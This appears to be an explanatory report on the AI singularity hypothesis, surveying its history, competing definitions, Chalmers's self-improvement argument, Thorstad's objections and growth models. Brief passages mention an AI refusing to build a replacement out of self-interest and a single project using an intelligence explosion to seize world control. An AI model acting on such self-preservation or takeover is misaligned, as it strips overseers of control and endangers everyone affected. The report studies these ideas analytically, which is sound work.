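# The AI singularity: what the idea claims, whether it can be tested, and how it is used in public debate

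## What people mean by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people alive today to predict. Most writers who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people to cause it. In the best-known version, researchers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process continues until machines are far more intelligent than people. Writers disagree about whether the defining feature is the speed of change, the impossibility of predicting what comes after it, or the existence of superhuman minds. Evidence for one of these may not support the others.

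### From an obituary to a bestseller

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) introduced the word in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, a mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam described a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. He did not mention intelligent machines. Because Ulam summarised the conversation without quotation marks, it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". Later writers have often presented the sentence as von Neumann's own.

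The idea of runaway machine intelligence has a separate origin. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur".

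The version usually cited appeared six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so the first of them would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is close to the idea Vernor Vinge later made central.

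Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used Ulam's word in connection with Good's machines. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a passage in which he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "human history will have reached a kind of singularity". He compared it to the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he also complained that nobody could now write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

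Vinge (1993) gave the fuller argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium. He described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and saw four ways to reach it. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do the same, people might connect themselves to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge's singularity therefore requires minds beyond the human level, but not necessarily AI. He wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," and thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress.

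The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the emphasis to speed. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid and its impact so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

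Kurzweil changes the definition again in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where the singularity is the merging of people with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that extend the brain. He keeps his date of around 2045. A reviewer in The New Republic (*The Prophet*) found this singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The change matters because a world of superintelligent machines and unaltered human brains would be a singularity by Vinge's definition but not by Kurzweil's 2024 definition.

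### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, he separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called Kurzweil's school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, the claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as human-level AI will arrive.

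Vinge's school is the *event horizon*, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, so once technology produces better minds than ours, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim adds that predicting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. For example, you would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it will move. On this view, the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge sometimes made the strong claim himself. According to a record kept by Elon University, he told *Wired* in a 1995 interview that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and gave this as the reason for the name.

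The *intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, a single improvement produces about ten in all, including itself, before the chain dies out. At 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky expected the process to produce "minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human" before it reached physical limits.

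Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Kurzweil and Vinge are the clearest example. Both dated the arrival of superhuman intelligence, with Vinge saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but they disagreed about what anyone can know about the time afterwards. Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, and he wrote that by 2100 the machine part of human intelligence will outdo the unaided brain by a factor of trillions of trillions. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can know that.

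The strong explosion claim undermines the same forecast for a different reason. Extending Moore's law (the long-running trend of shrinking transistors) to the year 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the research. The explosion claim also fits poorly with the event horizon claim, because anyone who predicts a steep rise in intelligence that ends at physical limits has predicted a good deal about the world after smarter-than-human minds.

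Absolute unpredictability looks like the hardest of the strong claims to defend. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess who will win. In an online debate preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor similarly argued that even if people are as ants to superhuman minds, they could still draw some simple conclusions about how those minds will behave. Vinge did not hold to the absolute version consistently. In his 1993 essay, he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and he considers what happens to the self when pieces of it can merge. These objections do not refute the weaker claim that people may foresee some broad features of such a world but few of its details. Kurzweil avoids the problem in another way, because he expects people to enhance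 their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

### Neighbouring terms

People often use "singularity" interchangeably with several other terms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, arrange the main ones as a causal chain: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and a singularity is the supposed end state. Separating them is helpful because recursive self-improvement might not cause an intelligence explosion, and an intelligence explosion might not lead to a singularity.

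*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) means that AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build AI that is more capable still. People may take part at every step or at none, so a claim about RSI is vague unless it specifies how much people are involved. It also matters whether a machine improves itself or designs a replacement. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

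Zhang and colleagues also use a distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak RSI, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. In strong RSI, it gets better at improving itself. They place almost all current self-improving language models in the weak category. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) describes two widely different examples of self-improvement. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that its human designers had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes, and some of the changes make it better at producing later ones. Klainerman thinks neither comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

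An *intelligence explosion* is RSI at a rising pace. RSI can happen without an explosion if each round of improvement is so much harder than the last that better AI only just makes up for the difficulty. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the think tank Forethought, divides the idea further by what AI has to speed up. A software explosion requires AI to improve only software. An AI-technology explosion also requires it to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion requires it to speed up chip manufacturing as well, where the delays are longest because factories have to be built.

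Even specialists conflate the process and the end state. Yudkowsky is annoyed by "Singularity paste", but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, says that later authors have called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity". It cites Kurzweil and Vinge, who did not mean the same thing as Good or as each other.

*Superintelligence* is intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The term describes a level of ability, however quickly it is reached, and human engineers could in principle reach it slowly, with no feedback loop. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. It may be a step on the way to a singularity, but popular writing often equates AGI with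 the singularity. For example, a 2011 *New Yorker* piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction described the singularity as the moment when AI becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind".

Mathematicians used the word before any of these writers did. A function has a singularity at a point where it stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. Kurzweil's example is 1/x as x approaches zero. Growth has a *finite-time singularity* if its formula reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, a quantity equal to 1 divided by the number of years left before a deadline is 1 a year ahead, 12 a month ahead and 365 a day ahead, and it has no value at the deadline itself. Exponential growth never does this, because something that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date.

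*Super-exponential growth*, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, may or may not have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil believes that some technologies grow "double" exponentially, with the growth rate itself growing exponentially, but even that curve is finite on every date. He says in both books that rates of change will not become infinite, and he describes the word "singularity" as "a metaphor". The common objection that nothing physical grows to infinity therefore doesn't apply to his claim, though it is relevant to anyone who takes a date from an equation that goes to infinity.

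Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", has another technical meaning in complex analysis, where it refers to a point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. This meaning fits unpredictability better than it fits a runaway process, though Ulam did not say whether he intended it.

### Three test cases

If AI came to beat people at everything by a wide margin but improved only slowly, perhaps because each new generation was much harder to build than the last, there would be superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. This would be true even if the AI did all the work of building its successors. The event-horizon claim would apply in full, because it depends on the gap between minds and not on how fast the gap opens. In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that the "fundamental reason" for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human, so he would have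 had to call this a singularity. He would have been wrong about what it was like, though, since he expected progress to become much more rapid once such minds were driving it. Whether change would accelerate is an open question, but AI that improves slowly could still speed up medicine or energy research a great deal.

Suppose that AI makes research run ten times faster and that the speed then levels off. Each year now brings what used to take a decade. The core claim of accelerating change holds, since the past turned out to be a bad guide, but the strong claim fails, because the curve flattens where extrapolation predicted it would keep climbing. If AI research was among the fields that sped up, RSI took place, but it stopped after a single factor of ten, so it was not Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Whether it could resume depends on why it stopped. In Forethought's terms, the software loop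 might be exhausted while AI has barely begun to speed up chip design and manufacture. The event-horizon claim requires smarter minds, which faster research does not by itself produce.

Some looser definitions do fit this case. In a 1989 story, the science-fiction writer Marc Stiegler described the singularity as a time when the effort to keep up with change will overwhelm us. An old document of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, defined it as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest", just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition names a moment without giving any reason to care about it.

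In a final scenario, AI that is no smarter than people takes over most office work within a few years and throws politics and the labour market into turmoil. This could satisfy Ulam's sentence, and it fits the broader half of the dictionary's definition, in which technological innovation "radically transforms society". It is also compatible with the core claim of accelerating change, but it involves neither an intelligence explosion nor an event horizon. Vinge considered something similar and did not call it a singularity, because without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, but he counted that as a symptom of the approaching singularity.

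This last case depends on whether thinking faster counts as being smarter. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster, and he thought strong superhumanity would be something more. He doubted, for example, that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to any human insight. An office where human-level AI has replaced the staff and thinks a hundred times faster than they did is arguably superhuman in the weak sense.

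### The version under examination

The rest of this report mainly examines a claim that the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of it, has formulated in three parts: AI systems become able to improve their own intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and the result is AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This resembles Yudkowsky's strong explosion claim, without the comparison to a chain reaction. It includes no date and no assertion that the future is unknowable, so neither a failed forecast by Kurzweil nor a successful prediction about life with superhuman machines would refute it. Superhuman AI that developed slowly would not satisfy the claim, which requires acceleration. A tenfold speed-up that levels off may satisfy the first part, and for a while the second, but not the third. The third part is the least precise, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and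 there is no agreed scale on which one mind is ten times as intelligent as another.

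## The argument from self-improving AI to superintelligence

The argument for a runaway process begins with Good's point that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

This reasoning has a gap, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added a step that closes the gap. If people designed the machine, it is at most as intelligent as the best machine people can design. A machine that can improve on the best human design can therefore improve on itself, and the same reasoning applies to each of its successors. This shows only that each machine could build a better one, and whether an explosion follows depends on how much better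 each one is.

### Gains that add up and gains that fade

Suppose an AI system builds a successor that is 10 percent better at designing AI than itself. The next system might improve on that successor by another 10 percent, by 12 percent or by only 5 percent. If later generations continue the pattern, design ability, as a multiple of the first system's, grows as follows.

| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 14 | Eventually |
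|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | no limit |
| 10%, 12%, 14.4%, ... | 2.0 | 9.5 | 105 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | levels off at 1.21 |

With steady gains of 10 percent per generation, design ability passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. With rising gains, it does so in the 14th. With gains that halve each time, it never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations follow. Every machine in this last case is still better than its maker, as Good's reasoning requires, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

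The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers, noting that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his argument specifies a minimum gain for every generation, which excludes such a series. Both are right about the logic, but whether real machines would achieve the minimum gain remains an open question.

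If gains fell from 10 percent to 5 percent and stayed there, the process would continue, and design ability would still pass 100 times its starting level in the 94th generation. Design ability can grow without limit even if the gains keep shrinking. This happens, for example, if each gain is 10 percent divided by the number of the generation (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on), although design ability would then take more than 600 generations to double. "Diminishing returns" can describe any of these cases, so the phrase is of little use unless the rate is also given.

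The table also doesn't show how long each generation takes, so forty-nine generations could take a few weeks or several centuries. Chalmers suggests that the later steps would be quick because the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, but he treats speed and intelligence as separate, so one could increase without the other.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false:

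1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond the human level soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI beyond the human level, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something prevents it. He defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI beyond the human level as more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

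He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers, including John Searle, deny that a simulated brain would have a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer can emulate human thought, because the brain relies on unusual quantum processes. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. The evolutionary argument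 is less secure. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves extremely rarely, any intelligent beings will find that it evolved in their own case. Human existence may therefore be little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave this argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and simulating a brain may not be either, because a more faithful simulation of an average brain is still an average brain. Brain simulation therefore gives the second premise the least direct support, although it is the method that best supports the first. Chalmers expects that simulated brains would help researchers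 find an extendible method, and that machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, already is one. Machine learning has produced today's most capable AI, which makes the second premise easier to accept than it was in 2010. Rejecting it would mean holding that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either for minds in general or for what people can build.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker must be able to produce a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again. This rules out the halving series in the table and allows the other two. Without the thesis, the argument has only Good's point that each machine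 can improve on the last, which is compatible with a total gain of 21 percent.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. Any ability that helps to create more of itself will do, such as programming, provided that it correlates with abilities people care about, such as doing science. Whether it does is a separate question, since a great programmer may be no better at making peace. David Thorstad, the hypothesis's best-known philosophical critic, agreed with Chalmers in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that doubts about the word "intelligence" don't defeat the argument. Someone could replace the word with scores on a hundred reasoning tests.

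Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small but led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It cannot show that large returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, which the loop would require to continue.

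These criticisms leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false. Chalmers admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument for it. He was disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it.

Chalmers also reported a parody that a teacher put to him at a discussion in Berkeley. A "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers, could teach people to be even better teachers, so there would be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, partly because human brains have limits. That is a good answer, but it means that the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion.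 Gains in AI design would have to carry over from one generation to the next in a way that gains in teaching may not, and only facts about AI design can show whether they do.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational. People might decide to stop, governments might ban the research, or an AI might see that building a more intelligent successor is not in its interests. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle.

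The qualification does not make the argument circular, because not everything that would prevent superintelligence counts as a defeater. A ceiling on intelligence at the human level would not count, so if there is one, the conclusion is false. But the qualification does make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. If there were a nine in ten chance that people would stop the process, Chalmers's conclusion could be true and superintelligence would still be improbable.

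Chalmers lists shortages among possible defeaters, but he admits that the line between lacking the ability to do something and lacking the circumstances is blurry. Suppose that AI systems know how to design fifty more generations, but the supply of chips runs out after five. Chalmers and Thorstad would agree about what happened, but Chalmers could call the shortage a defeater and keep his conclusion, while Thorstad would count it as a reason to have doubted an explosion in the first place.

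### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

If a system makes most of its own improvements, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows by a steady percentage if recalcitrance stays constant, as in the 10 percent series, and by a rising percentage if recalcitrance falls. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, and the system becomes a thousand times more intelligent within 17.9 months and infinitely intelligent at 18 months.

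Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers what happens if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The system applies more effort as it improves, but each improvement also takes more effort, so it gains about the same amount every year. For example, a system that starts at 100 units and gains 10 a year improves by 10 percent, then 9.1 percent, then 8.3 percent. Its intelligence never levels off, but it takes 990 years to grow a hundredfold. Benthall complains that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. This is not quite fair, because Bostrom does expect improvements to simulated brains to run into diminishing returns, as Thorstad notes.

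Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could streamline the first simulated brain, feed an AI far more data, or run it on more and faster hardware. Thorstad considers each of these possibilities and finds them plausible, but sees no reason to think that the gains would continue for long enough. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, participants added that such gains are available only once and that developers would probably have used them up already. One asked why an AI that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers of language models have since done roughly this, training them on much of the public internet from early on.

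Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns falling recalcitrance, which Bostrom's steepest curve requires. Bostrom supports it by supposing that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort of improving them stays roughly constant, a rate he calls broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose sharply, with a doubling in chip capacity taking about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chip capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The growth in research effort suggests that recalcitrance has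 been rising. That removes the main support for the steepest curve, but it does not exclude an explosion in which optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad also raises five objections that would apply to any defence of an intelligence explosion. The first concerns the burden of proof. The hypothesis requires growth to accelerate until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad considers this implausible on its face, so he thinks its defenders need strong evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible. He points out that even rapid growth usually slows down. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, but demographers now expect the total to level off.

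A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, replied that accelerating growth is one of the more robust patterns in world history, because economic growth has sped up over the very long run. On this view, further acceleration would continue the trend and would not be extraordinary. Whether the claim is extraordinary therefore depends on which part of history one compares it with. Data about the past can inform that choice, but one cannot deduce it by logic. Population growth shows that a very long acceleration can end.

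Another commenter asked why growth would have to be "sustained" when a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "sustained", which here refers to growth through several orders of magnitude, however long that takes. Forty-nine gains of 10 percent would be enough even if they all came in one week, whereas five would be too few.

### Ideas that get harder to find

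Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad doesn't expect AI systems that do research to avoid this pattern, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it. He makes a small exception for the work of mastering existing knowledge, which AI handles well. He argues that even a slight fall in productivity would become large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

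His best-documented case also supports the main reply to him. Ideas became harder to find, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because companies increased their research effort enough to compensate. The same commenter who cited economic history argued that the research output of AI systems could likewise grow faster than the difficulty of improving them. Chip companies had to hire more engineers, but AI has the advantage that improving itself supplies some of the extra effort. Yudkowsky calls this "cognitive reinvestment".

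Suppose that, in the earlier series of steady 10 percent gains, a system with 10 percent more design ability does research 10 percent faster. If each gain takes 8 percent more work than the last, every generation is about 2 percent shorter than the one before, and progress accelerates. If each gain takes 15 percent more work, every generation is about 4.5 percent longer, and the 49th takes about eight times as long as the first. Design ability still rises a hundredfold, but at a slowing pace, so there is no intelligence explosion.

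The dispute therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and researchers can try to measure both rates. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but he notes that some arguments for the singularity hypothesis already assume this. To refute those arguments, he would have to show that difficulty grows faster than effort.

### Bottlenecks

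More research effort achieves little if researchers spend their time waiting for slower steps to finish. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. He expects some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up. Computer scientists have worked for decades on search methods and neural networks, which may already be close to the best possible. New hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

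The disagreement is about how much of the work cannot be sped up. If that share were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the maximum speed-up would be a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The limit applies to how quickly new generations arrive, not to how much each one improves. If each generation still improved design ability by 10 percent, and generations arrived at ten times the old pace, design ability would keep growing exponentially. A bottleneck like this would prevent progress from accelerating indefinitely, but it would not by itself prevent superintelligence.

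Defenders reply that the loop can bypass the slowest steps, because better software can run on existing chips. Forethought distinguishes such a software explosion from explosions that also need new factories. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck on the way to human-level AI was software, not hardware.

Benthall doubts that an AI could improve itself far through software alone. He takes prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways to get better at it: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions and collecting better data. Calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate, and the hardware limits their speed. A system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it sees any evidence, and better data has to come from outside the system. These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how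 far today's systems are from them, and a ceiling on accuracy matters only to a system near it. A better algorithm can also make a system faster on the same chip by reaching the same answer in fewer steps.

Experiments may be a harder constraint. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers choosing which hypothesis to test next. More intelligent researchers chose better, but a test took the same time whoever ran it. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed about 900 units of time to make every available discovery in a simulated physical field, compared with about 9 in a digital one where tests were a hundred times faster. The result partly reflects Luuk's assumptions, because the duration of a test was fixed in advance and intelligent researchers could not invent quicker ones. Luuk accepts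 that the constraint is weaker in purely digital work. Research on AI software is digital, but its experiments include training runs that can occupy large numbers of chips for weeks. AI companies could measure how much of the research depends on such experiments.

### Physical limits

Thorstad next objects that growth in nature usually stops when it runs into finite resources or physical laws. He uses computer chips as his example. Packing more transistors into the same area has made overheating a problem, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers may find ways around some of these obstacles, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

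Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but thinks they probably lie far above the human level. Evolution was not optimizing for the most intelligent possible mind, so it would be surprising if it had recently come close to producing one. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. On mathematical limits, Muehlhauser (2012) says that he and his co-author agree with McDermott that P probably does not equal NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They deny that this counts against an intelligence explosion.

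The existence of a limit shows only that growth ends somewhere. With gains of 10 percent per generation, design ability would grow more than a hundredfold if growth stopped after fifty generations, but would not even double if it stopped after seven. The outcome therefore depends on how far away the limits are, and nobody has measured that for intelligence. Chalmers gives a reason to think that there is room above the human level, but it would take a stronger argument to show that there is room for a gap like the one between people and mice. Thorstad's chip example concerns one technology and does not show how much more intelligence could come from better use of existing chips.

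### Large inputs, small improvements

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He also compares a chip from 1972, with 3,500 transistors, to one from 2022, with 114 billion. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. If it grows more slowly, exponential growth in intelligence requires even faster growth in computing power.

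Part of this exchange depends on the choice of scale. A chess player whose Elo rating is 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten times as much as that opponent. A steady rise in Elo rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers notes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some other measure, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, but intuition does not determine whether a chess program's improvement should be described as tenfold or as 400 points.

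Another reply is that Thorstad's figures compare computing power with performance, while the proportionality thesis compares the design ability of one system with that of the next. A system could satisfy the thesis by finding better algorithms, without using more transistors. The figures are much more relevant if AI improves mainly by using more computing power, because a steady 10 percent gain would then need ever larger amounts of it.

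Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had done so. Researchers have since proposed one, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and it has grown exponentially. That answers the factual part of his challenge, but he could still ask whether a machine that completes tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent, or twice as good at designing AI.

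### Danger without an explosion

Thorstad criticizes an argument, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that an intelligence explosion would let a single project gain control of the world before anyone could react, and that the resulting machine might well have harmful goals. People who worry about AI often reply that dangerous AI does not require an explosion. This reply is compatible with his criticism, and he commends attempts to argue for catastrophe without an explosion, but he thinks they face extra difficulties. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond. If it is less powerful, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity and not merely cause a financial disaster or misfire weapons. If the danger is distant, safety research based on today's systems may be useless by the time it arrives.

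In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained about people who defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI grows more capable without accelerating and without leaving people far behind. He regards this as a different claim that needs its own discussion. His point about definitions is fair, but the weaker claim could still be true and important.

Chalmers has a fallback of this kind. He argues that even if AI came close to the limit of what better algorithms can do, faster hardware and many copies could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a system that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. The commenter who defended growth in research effort similarly thought that it would matter a great deal in practice if AI supplied vastly more intellectual labour than people do, whether or not any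 single system was vastly more intelligent. In the halving series, if the first system matched a good human researcher, the last would be only 21 percent better at design, but a company could run a million copies of it.

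## The mathematics of runaway growth

Models of an intelligence explosion usually express the balance between research effort and the difficulty of finding new ideas in a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems on some scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so if r is 1, A grows exponentially, by a steady percentage. That percentage falls over time if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1, in which case the formula has a finite-time singularity.

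In this table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.5 | 12 | 33 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

The three curves are close together after one year. With these starting values, the singularity comes after 1/(r − 1) years, which is 4 years if the exponent r is 1.25 but 100 years if r is 1.01. At year 4, the value is 59 if r is 1.01 and 51 if r is 0.99. Measurements of AI progress are too noisy to distinguish these two curves, although only the one with r = 1.01 ever reaches infinity.

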